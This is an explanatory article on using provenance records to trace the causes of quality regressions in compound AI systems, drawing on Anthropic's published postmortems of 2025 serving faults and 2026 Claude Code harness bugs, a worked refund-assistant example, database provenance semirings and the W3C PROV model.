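# Provenance tracking for finding the causes of AI behavior changes

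## Compound AI systems, regressions and provenance

Provenance tracking for an AI product means recording what was used to produce each output and where each component came from: the model, its instructions, and the documents in its input. When the product starts giving worse answers, these records can help its operators find the change responsible, which may be their own or a supplier's.

The search is hard because a product built on a language model usually contains much more than the model. Researchers call such a product a compound AI system. The term comes from a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley, which defines it as a system that tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) repeats this definition. A second survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), excludes a model that has only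 had further training and has no other component around it.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support assistant about a refund. The software searches an index of the shop's policy documents, adds the best matches and some standing instructions to the model's input, and lets the model call a tool that looks up the order. The model then writes the answer. The harness is the software that builds this input, sets the model's options and runs its tools.

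### What can change

*Compass* (2026), a study of how to run compound AI systems efficiently, defines a configuration as an assignment of a value to every parameter of every component. The number of possible configurations grows quickly. In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a team choosing among three models, two document collections and three prompts, which already makes 18 configurations.

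The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the most obvious thing that can change. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same machine-learning conference submissions under the same prompt. Across 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated on the accept side was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. Chance played little part in this drop, since on a sample of 24 papers, a second run of either version moved only one paper onto or off the accept side.

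A team can also receive a new model version without asking for one if it uses an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions behind the alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, after a first release on 28 May. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that a full model ID always refers to the same weights, while the short aliases for some older Claude models point to the most recent dated version.

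The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Its effect depends on the model. Guo ran the Claude reviews through Claude Code, a client program with its own system prompt. Replacing that prompt with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% of papers to 57%, but changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. Each request also carries sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, and reasoning settings, which control how much working the model does before it answers. Switching models can force these settings to change too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and has no option to turn reasoning off, so a team that moves to it from a model running at temperature zero changes at least the temperature as well as the model.

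The document index and the retriever, which picks passages from it, can affect answer quality more than the model does. Lukassen and colleagues tested a question-answering system that had to find two relevant paragraphs among about 500. The retriever's top two results contained the needed paragraphs 76% of the time, and its top twelve contained them 97% of the time. Answers averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2 with no retrieval, 1.48 with the top two paragraphs, and 1.71 when a language model reordered the top twelve and kept the best two. Retrieval explained more of the variation in quality than the choice among three models did, but one of the retrieval options was no retrieval, which is a more drastic change than most index updates.

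Tools and harness code also change, and the team doesn't always own them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed how its hosted agent harness handles compaction, which shortens a long history to fit the model's input. Compaction now runs in the background unless the customer turns this off.

The remaining component is the serving hardware and software, which run the model. Different chips can round the same arithmetic differently. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when behavior changes under a stable ID. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

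Customers can rarely see such changes, and they can also suspect one that didn't happen. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests unannounced infrastructure changes as the reason. A single pair of outputs is weak evidence for that, because a compound system can return different outputs on repeated calls even at temperature zero, as Lukassen and colleagues point out.

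### When a change counts as a regression

A behavior regression is a measurable worsening of a system's outputs between two points in time or two versions. To measure it, a team needs to use the same questions and marking scheme each time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of test cases, which a team reruns whenever it changes the model version, the prompt templates, the ranking algorithm or a large part of the documents. The team compares the results to find broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and ignores changes that only affect wording.

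Calling a change a worsening also requires a standard to judge it by. In Guo's 24-paper sample, Opus 4.6 placed 82% of its reviews on the accept side and Opus 5.5 placed 12%. Human reviewers placed 31% of theirs there, so the later version was closer to the human rate.

An average can hide a regression altogether. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such questions among those the old model answered correctly:

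NFR = Pr(new answer wrong | old answer right)

In one example, the open-weight model Qwen2.5 correctly picks the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 picks the howler monkey. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same pattern in models that grade search results. With one of the paper's two prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved on version 3.1 overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly.

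Now suppose that the refund assistant's error rate rises from 4% to 9% in a week when the document index (R), the prompt (P) and the model version (M) all changed. If the team measures both rates on the same 1,000 questions, the assistant got 40 wrong before and gets 90 wrong now. The net rise is 50, but the changes may also have fixed up to 40 old errors, so the number of negative flips is between 50 and 90. The negative flip rate is then between 5.2% and 9.4% of the 960 questions the assistant used to answer correctly. The team can start its diagnosis with the negative flips.

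### The record of one answer

*PROV-DM* (2013), a model for provenance records from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. For an AI output, this is a structured record of the inputs, processes and parties behind it and of the links between them. Formal provenance models give each kind of link an exact meaning. Lineage is the part of provenance that covers which data and versions an artifact derives from, such as which policy files went into an index. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes traces, which let people inspect the pieces of a run, from provenance, which adds typed relations among those pieces.

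One of the flipped questions comes from a customer who bought headphones from the shop 20 days ago and wants to return them. The shop allows returns for 30 days, but the assistant replies that the limit is 14 days and cites the refund policy. The table compares the record of this answer with that of a correct answer to the same question a week earlier.

| Ingredient | Correct answer, a week earlier | Wrong answer |
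|---|---|---|
| Model requested | support-model (alias) | support-model (alias) |
| Model that responded (M) | support-model-0115 | support-model-0302 |
| System prompt (P) | refunds v11, hash 7c1e | refunds v12, hash b94a |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | temperature 0.2, low effort | the same |
| Document index (R) | snapshot of 2 March | snapshot of 10 March |
| Retriever | search 2.3 | search 2.3 |
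| Documents retrieved | refund-policy v6 | refund-policy v6, seller-terms v1 |
| Tools | order-lookup 1.8 | order-lookup 1.8 |
| Harness code | commit 5f02 | commit 5f02 |
| Provider's serving hardware and software | unknown | unknown |

A snapshot is a fixed copy of the index that the team can retrieve later. The content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the prompt's text, so editing the text changes the hash even if someone forgot to raise the version number.

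OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes monitoring data, covers much of this record in its *Gen AI* attribute list. The list has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, so a team can see when an alias switches to a different model. It also covers the system instructions, the prompt's name, the data source, the retrieved documents, the tool definitions and the temperature. The list, which OpenTelemetry has since moved to its own repository, has no field for a prompt version or an index snapshot, so a team using only this list would have to add those entries for P and R itself.

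This record shows the team which components and settings were in use and which have changed since the week before. The team can rule out updates to the retriever, tools, settings and harness, because there were none, but it can't rule out changes to the provider's serving hardware and software, which it can't see.

### Happening, influence and support

Wang and colleagues organize their survey around distinguishing three questions that people often confuse when examining an AI system's answer: what happened in the run, what influenced the output, and what evidence supports the output. Each question calls for a different kind of proof.

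The harness can log that the search returned the seller-terms page and that the page went into the model's input, but the page may still have had no effect on the output. W3C gives a similar example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting does not derive from it.

Causal attribution means establishing that an outcome would have differed, or been less likely, if a given factor had been different. Wang and colleagues argue that reading a log can't establish this. It takes something like replay, which reruns a recorded case with some parts held fixed and others changed, or ablation, which removes one part to measure its effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) sets out the procedure for a single failed run, whose trace is a sequence of steps τ = (s₁, s₂, …, s_T). The investigator replaces one step s_t with an alternative, reruns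 the later steps, and checks whether the run now succeeds. In the headphones example, the investigator could delete the seller-terms page from the search results and ask again several times, since one changed answer might be due to chance.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a model's output. A reader can check this support by comparing the texts, without running anything, and the same sources would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it. Contributive attribution looks for the sources that caused the output. The 2023 paper defined it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source in question, and *ContextCite* (2024) applied the idea to passages in the model's input.

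The two searches can give different results when a model misreads a passage. A corroborative search may find nothing, because no passage supports the false statement, while a contributive search can find the passage the model misread. The answer about the headphones may be an example. The refund policy contradicts the 14-day limit, and the seller-terms page applies that limit only to goods from outside sellers. Neither page supports the answer, but the seller-terms page may still have caused it.

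A citation in a model's answer is poor evidence that the cited document influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) counts a citation as faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement, and describes how a model can answer from what it learned in training and then add a plausible source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. At that rate, a team that treats citations as a record of what influenced the answer will regularly investigate the wrong page.

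### What the record leaves open

Any of the three changes could have produced the 14-day answer. The new index added the seller-terms page. The new prompt could be the cause if it tells the assistant to give one definite answer and leave out exceptions, and the new model version could be the cause if it tends to misidentify which sellers a rule covers. Undoing all three changes would probably bring the error rate back to about 4%, but the team would lose whatever the changes had improved and still not know the cause.

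Each of R, P and M can be old or new, which makes eight combinations. The 4% comes from the all-old combination and the 9% from the all-new one. If the changes went live one at a time, two of the other six combinations ran for a few days during the week, and the remaining four never ran. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the list of suspect changes, needs only a few of these combinations and works well when a single change is responsible.

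It can mislead when the effect of one change depends on another. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, going from no retrieval to the best retrieval added 1.23 points to the smallest model's average score but only 0.65 to the largest model's. Similarly, the seller-terms page might do no harm under the old prompt or with the old model. In that case, there is no simple answer to whether R or M caused the regression, and the team has to work out how the changes act together.

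*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that investigators must run the alternative history before blaming a failure on the original one. It also calls for measuring how often restored runs agree with reference runs, because a replay that fails to reproduce the original conditions tests a different situation.

The refund team can attempt such a test only because it kept the old prompt and index snapshot, and only while the provider still serves the old model version. How much do records like these help a team diagnose a regression, and what else does it need to find the cause?

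## How Anthropic traced two periods of worse Claude output

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two investigations into regressions. Both began with users complaining that Claude had become worse. Each time, Anthropic found three separate causes, none of them new model weights. In 2025 the causes were in the hardware and software that serve the models. In 2026 they were in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

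### August to September 2025: three serving faults

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that staff at first couldn't tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Two requests for the same model can therefore run on different hardware.

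The first fault was a routing error that began on 5 August. It sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the longest input a model accepts) of one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers.

At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and this accidentally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

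The routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Some customers could get worse output from Sonnet 4 repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

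The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed an incorrect configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

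The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates the serving code into instructions for the TPU. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software draws one at random. Anthropic's software draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. It must rank the tokens first, which is slow because Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips. To save time, the software used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make small mistakes among the least probable ones.

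The compiler fault sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 97% probability as the next word after "The capital of France is". If the operation drops "Paris", the software has to choose among words that together had a 3% probability.

The top-k fault existed before the regression. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where it should always choose that token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers to make them faster, so two steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem properly, and removed the workaround because they thought it was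 no longer needed. The workaround had also been masking the top-k fault, which now began to affect users.

### What delayed the diagnosis

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, tried the change by hand, and deployed it to a small group. None of this caught the degradation. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message and correct the line, so it still passes a benchmark that scores only the finished program.

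The routing fault would have been hard to see even in a benchmark run on the production servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 8 of 1,000 questions would have reached the wrong server. If all of those answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points.

Complaints were confusing too, because the faults had different symptoms and rates on each platform. By 26 August all three faults were active, and Sonnet 4 users were exposed to the first two and possibly the third. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change, which looked like standard maintenance. Anthropic says it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes.

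Anthropic's privacy and security controls also kept engineers from seeing many of the prompts they needed to reproduce the faults. To protect users, these controls restrict when engineers can read conversations with Claude, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The compiler fault was hard to reproduce in any case, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

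Anthropic diagnosed the problems in stages. It had already reported a serving problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, as the developer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time. On 9 September its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two more problems as resolved, one in Sonnet 4 and one in both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later Anthropic added that the second problem had also affected Opus 3.

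Engineers first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the sampling change for that model on 4 September. Only afterwards did they notice that complaints about Opus 3 matched the same fault, and they rolled back the change there on 12 September. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. A record of which models ran the new sampling code would have given them a list of models to check on 4 September.

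The engineers finally identified the compiler fault with a small program that reproduced it. The program gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors, so they could rule out a mistake in the program itself. They then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

A fault that makes requests fail is much easier to notice than one that makes answers worse, because servers automatically log errors but not poor answers. In January 2026, a configuration mismatch between servers overloaded part of Anthropic's infrastructure, and users of Opus 4.5 saw more errors. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports about two hours of disruption over two incidents. The routing fault of 2025, which made answers worse, ran for 30 days before the first fix.

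### March to April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The second wave of complaints started in early March 2026. Users said Claude Code had become less intelligent, forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, staff could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected, which left the software around the model as the remaining possible source. The three causes they eventually found affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

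The first change was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long on high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program. When users complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April and said lowering it had been the wrong tradeoff.

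The effort setting was therefore never a hidden cause, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind a loss in quality that looked slight in its tests.

The second cause was a bug in a cost-saving feature. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for past edits remain available to the model on later turns. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed input, which makes the next request in a conversation cheaper and faster. After a long pause, the input drops out of the cache and the servers must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour would use up a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

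Anthropic's engineers wanted to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. But in the version they released on 26 March, after one such pause, every later request in that session carried an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. Claude kept working with less and less of its own reasoning to refer to.

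The repeated deletions also kept the cached input from matching the next request, so the servers had to reprocess more of the input. Anthropic believes this is why users reached their limits sooner. The seemingly unrelated complaints about quality and usage probably came from the same bug.

The third cause was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The model tends to write at length, and the instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

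### Why it looked like one decline

Much of the confusion arose because the problems started and ended on different dates and occurred under different conditions. From 4 March, Claude reasoned less for users on default settings. From 26 March, these users also lost Claude's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour. Anthropic returned the default effort setting to high on 7 April, but the caching bug continued until 10 April. The current version of Claude Code then had none of the three problems for six days, until Anthropic added the length limit.

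Users who had manually selected high effort and never left a session idle for an hour would have noticed nothing before 16 April. Others who often returned to old sessions might have seen little improvement on 7 April and concluded that reasoning effort was unrelated to the problem. Together, reports from users like these looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that had lasted for weeks.

Two changes unrelated to the cache made it hard for Anthropic's own staff to reproduce the caching bug. One was a server-side experiment with message queuing that ran only for internal users, so staff weren't using quite the same system as customers. The other was a change to how Claude Code displays the model's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had.

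The bug also got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by employees. It appeared only in stale sessions, so tests that started a fresh session would miss it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the other relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that missing context had been part of the problem. The test is limited evidence that the reviewer would have prevented the bug, because Anthropic chose changes it already knew were faulty and didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound ones.

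Engineers identified the length limit through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and scoring the results on a broader set of evaluations than they had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this figure. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops of that size by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely.

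A drop this small is easy to miss. Suppose the model passes 70% of coding tasks and engineers try each version of the prompt on a separate set of 1,000 tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. If Anthropic's 3% means percentage points, the drop is only one and a half times that. Using the same tasks for both versions would reduce the noise, but engineers would still need tasks on which the length limit matters.

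Anthropic also says the instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. The 3% may therefore apply only to that particular prompt.

Some users doubted that Anthropic had removed the instruction. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who reported still finding it in the system prompt and wrote a script to counteract five failure modes. The article treats the better output that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the improvement which changes mattered.

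### What a per-request record would have shown

The table lists judgments about whether a record like the refund assistant's would have pointed to each of the six causes, if Anthropic had kept one for every request with the serving software and servers filled in. The judgments are this reference's own, based on the dates and mechanisms in Anthropic's two accounts.

| Cause | Live until first fix | Would the record have pointed to it? | What else the diagnosis needed |
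|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Yes, by showing short requests on long-context servers | A comparison of answer quality between groups of servers |
| TPU misconfiguration | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Partly, by linking bad answers to TPUs with the new configuration | A check for out-of-place characters, and a rollback |
| Compiler fault in token selection | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 (Opus 3: 12 September) | Only as far as the new sampling code, which exposed an older fault | A small program that reproduced the fault, and a comparison with correct results |
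| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Yes, since effort is a setting on each request | Evidence of how users valued quality against speed |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Partly, by showing the deletion instruction on request after request | The order of requests in a session, the idle time before them, and a test without the two experiments |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Yes for the new prompt version, no for the line responsible | Line-by-line ablation on broader evaluations |

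The record would have narrowed the search in all six cases without proving any of the causes. Even for the routing fault, someone would have had to check whether the long-context servers gave worse answers.

Its main use would have been to connect complaints with changes, which Anthropic couldn't easily do in August 2025. Let q be the share of requests that go to the wrong servers, and suppose that each of these is k times as likely as a normal request to lead to a complaint. Then

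total complaints, relative to normal = 1 − q + kq

share of complaints from misrouted requests = kq / (1 − q + kq)

With q at 0.8% and k at an assumed 10, total complaints rise by about 7%, which could pass for ordinary variation. But misrouted requests account for about 75 of every 1,000 complaints, compared with the 8 expected from their share of traffic. When q reaches 16%, complaints rise to 2.4 times their normal level, which is noticeable even without a record.

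This comparison works only if each complaint has an identifier that links it to the request. A button inside the product can attach one automatically, but a social media post usually has none. No one has to read the conversation to make the comparison, so it would have avoided some of the difficulty that privacy controls caused.

Claude Code's users had a similar problem. According to InfoQ, some complained that the program passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. One commenter asked Anthropic to tell users whenever the system prompt changes. Even without such notices, users found useful evidence, and one audited thousands of session files. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

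### The remedies

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that could better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The production evaluations are meant to catch faults like the routing error, which tests run elsewhere can't detect. The company also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

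The software developer Mike Hearn objected that Anthropic was relying on evaluations where it should have had unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his observation that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs. He has a point, because ranking numbers has an exact right answer that engineers can check without a language benchmark. But a unit test could still have missed this bug, which depended on the batch size and the operations running around it.

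The 2025 measures didn't prevent the 2026 regressions, which came from a different layer of the product. Evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users reported. The new remedies therefore focus on Claude Code. More employees will use the exact version customers have, which should make it less likely that internal experiments hide a bug. The automated code reviewer will have access to more of the related repositories.

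Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to the system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes, and told its developers to make sure instructions meant for one model apply only to that model. It will also use a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence. A gradual release limits harm and also helps diagnosis, because engineers can compare the old and new versions while both run on similar traffic.

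InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and that Anthropic held that nobody needs a complete mental model of the codebase. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Engineers investigating a regression in code like this can't count on a colleague remembering why a line changed, so they depend more on the recorded history.

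## Provenance models and what their links mean

The refund assistant's record lists the parts that went into an answer, but not how they fitted together. Provenance models add links between the parts, and what an investigator can learn from a link depends on the model. The most informative links come from database research. For many database queries, an investigator can work out from the record alone what the result would have been without a particular input.

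### Where, why and how a database result arose

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains three kinds of provenance using the example of a small online travel portal. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers. Another lists tours and gives the agency, destination and type of transport for each.

Where-provenance identifies the cell from which a query copied a value. It can depend on how the query is written. For example, if two tables both contain the agency name HarborCruz, two queries that return identical results can copy the name from different tables.

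Why-provenance identifies sets of input rows that are each enough to produce the result. Suppose a query returns agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours is in the agency table and runs two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Its why-provenance contains two sets, each with the agency row and one of the tour rows, because either tour is enough for BayTours to qualify. A plain list of the three rows would not show this.

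How-provenance also describes how the query combined the rows. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced a way to write how-provenance as a polynomial. Each input row gets a variable. The database multiplies the variables of rows it uses together and adds the terms for different ways of reaching the same result.

Another query on the travel portal asks which phone number to call about tours in each city. One result is Santa Cruz with BayTours' number. To produce it, the query needs the BayTours row in the agency table, x, because that row contains the number. It also needs a BayTours tour in Santa Cruz, and there are two: a bus tour, y, and a boat tour, z. The provenance of the result is

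x·y + x·z

To find out what happens without a row, an investigator sets its variable to 0:

- Without the bus tour: x·0 + x·z = x·z, so the result survives.
- Without the agency row: 0·y + 0·z = 0, so the result disappears.
- Without either tour: x·0 + x·0 = 0, so the result disappears.

Green and colleagues proved that the polynomial gives the same answer as rerunning the query on the changed data, so the rerun is unnecessary. This holds for any query that only selects, combines, merges and trims rows. The proof is possible because the database follows a fixed, fully known rule for each of these operations, and each rule has a counterpart in the algebra.

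The polynomial contains more information than a list of contributing rows. In an example from the same paper, two results both use rows r and s. The first has the provenance 2r² + rs and the second has 2s² + rs. The term 2r² means that the query can produce the first result in two ways that each use r twice. Deleting r removes the first result but not the second, which still has the term 2s². The list of contributing rows is the same for both results, so it can't show this difference.

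The "semiring" in the paper's title is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules but need no subtraction. An investigator can answer different questions from one polynomial by choosing different values and operations. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) gives the example of security levels, where multiplication takes the stricter of two levels and addition takes the looser. If the agency row is public, the bus tour secret and the boat tour confidential, the Santa Cruz result is confidential, because a reader with confidential clearance could have got it from the agency row and the boat tour alone.

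### Where the algebra gets harder

Even in databases, some queries don't fit this scheme. If a query adds up salaries of 20, 10 and 15, deleting a row changes the total instead of removing the result. A table of the totals for every possible set of deletions would grow exponentially with the number of rows. Amsterdamer and colleagues solved this by attaching the variables to the values:

p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15

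Here ⊗ ties each salary to the row it came from. Setting p₃ to 0 gives the correct new total of 30.

A query can also ask for rows in one table that are missing from another. Deleting an input to such a query may make a new result appear. Amsterdamer and colleagues proposed a treatment of these queries but thought it was probably not definitive. *Data Flow Control* (2026), a paper on data safety rules for AI agents, notes that no universally accepted formulation yet exists for these queries, recursive queries, or queries over moving windows of rows.

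Some machine learning can be written as database queries too. *PROVQML* (Akinwale and Lee, 2026) does this for the training of simple models such as logistic regression. The system records how much each training example contributed to each update of the model's weights. In the paper's example, a bank analyst wants to know which past customers shifted the weights of a loan approval model.

That record shows what each customer contributed at the time. It doesn't directly show what the final model would have been without a given customer, because removing one changes the weights after the first update, which changes all later contributions. Since every step of the calculation is known, the analyst could still compute the answer exactly by repeating the training without that customer.

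### The W3C's general model

Most of what an AI product does is not a database query, so its operators need a model that can describe any kind of process. W3C's PROV-DM has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a document. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a search. An agent is anyone or anything responsible for an activity or entity, such as a person, an organization or a piece of software. The term is therefore broader than "AI agent".

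Four relations do most of the work:

- used(activity, entity): the activity began to use the entity.
- wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity): the activity finished producing the entity.
- wasDerivedFrom(new entity, old entity): the new entity is a transformation or an update of the old one, or someone built it from the old one.
- wasInformedBy(later activity, earlier activity): the later activity used something that the earlier one generated.

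Here is the wrong answer about the headphones as a PROV graph. For brevity, the graph leaves out the sampling settings and the earlier model call that requested the order lookup.

```
used(index-build, refund-policy-v6)
used(index-build, seller-terms-v1)
wasGeneratedBy(index-10-March, index-build)

used(search, question)
used(search, index-10-March)
wasGeneratedBy(refund-passage, search)
wasGeneratedBy(seller-passage, search)
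wasDerivedFrom(refund-passage, refund-policy-v6)
wasDerivedFrom(seller-passage, seller-terms-v1)

wasGeneratedBy(order-details, order-lookup)

used(model-call, question)
used(model-call, prompt-v12)
used(model-call, support-model-0302)
used(model-call, refund-passage)
used(model-call, seller-passage)
used(model-call, order-details)
wasInformedBy(model-call, search)
wasInformedBy(model-call, order-lookup)
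wasGeneratedBy(answer, model-call)

wasAssociatedWith(model-call, assistant)
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, shop)
```

An investigator can follow the links backwards from the answer to the model call, then to the passage about outside sellers, then through the search and the index to the page. The last two lines show who was responsible: the assistant made the call, and it acted for the shop.

The graph has no `wasDerivedFrom` link between the answer and either passage. A derivation requires influence, and PROV-DM doesn't define how to establish it. The harness can log every `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` link as it runs, but if it also adds a derivation link from the answer to everything in the model's input, it records guesses about influence as if they were facts.

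Derivation links don't always chain together either. In *Re: prov-o rec confusion*, Paul Groth (2013), replying for the W3C working group, told a user that derivation was no longer transitive because the group couldn't reach a consensus. It left the property out because it doesn't obviously hold in every case. In the refund assistant, for example, the refund passage derives from the index, and the index derives from every page the shop put into it, but the passage doesn't derive from the page about gift cards.

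PROV treats each version of something that changes, such as a document, as a separate entity, because an entity's attributes stay fixed for its lifetime (De Nies, 2013, *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*). A team investigating a regression therefore needs different identifiers for the index snapshots of 2 March and 10 March. If both were called "policy index", the graphs of the correct and the wrong answer would look the same at that point. The standard also defines checks on the order of events, which can expose a faulty record, such as one where a search used an index before it was built.

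### Adding prompts and model calls

PROV has no specific types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. An AI model invocation is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular AI model and generates a response. The model's entry includes its name, provider and temperature. A tool execution is another activity, and a wasInformedBy link connects it to any model invocation it relied on. The AI agent is a subtype of PROV's agent, and the responses belong to it.

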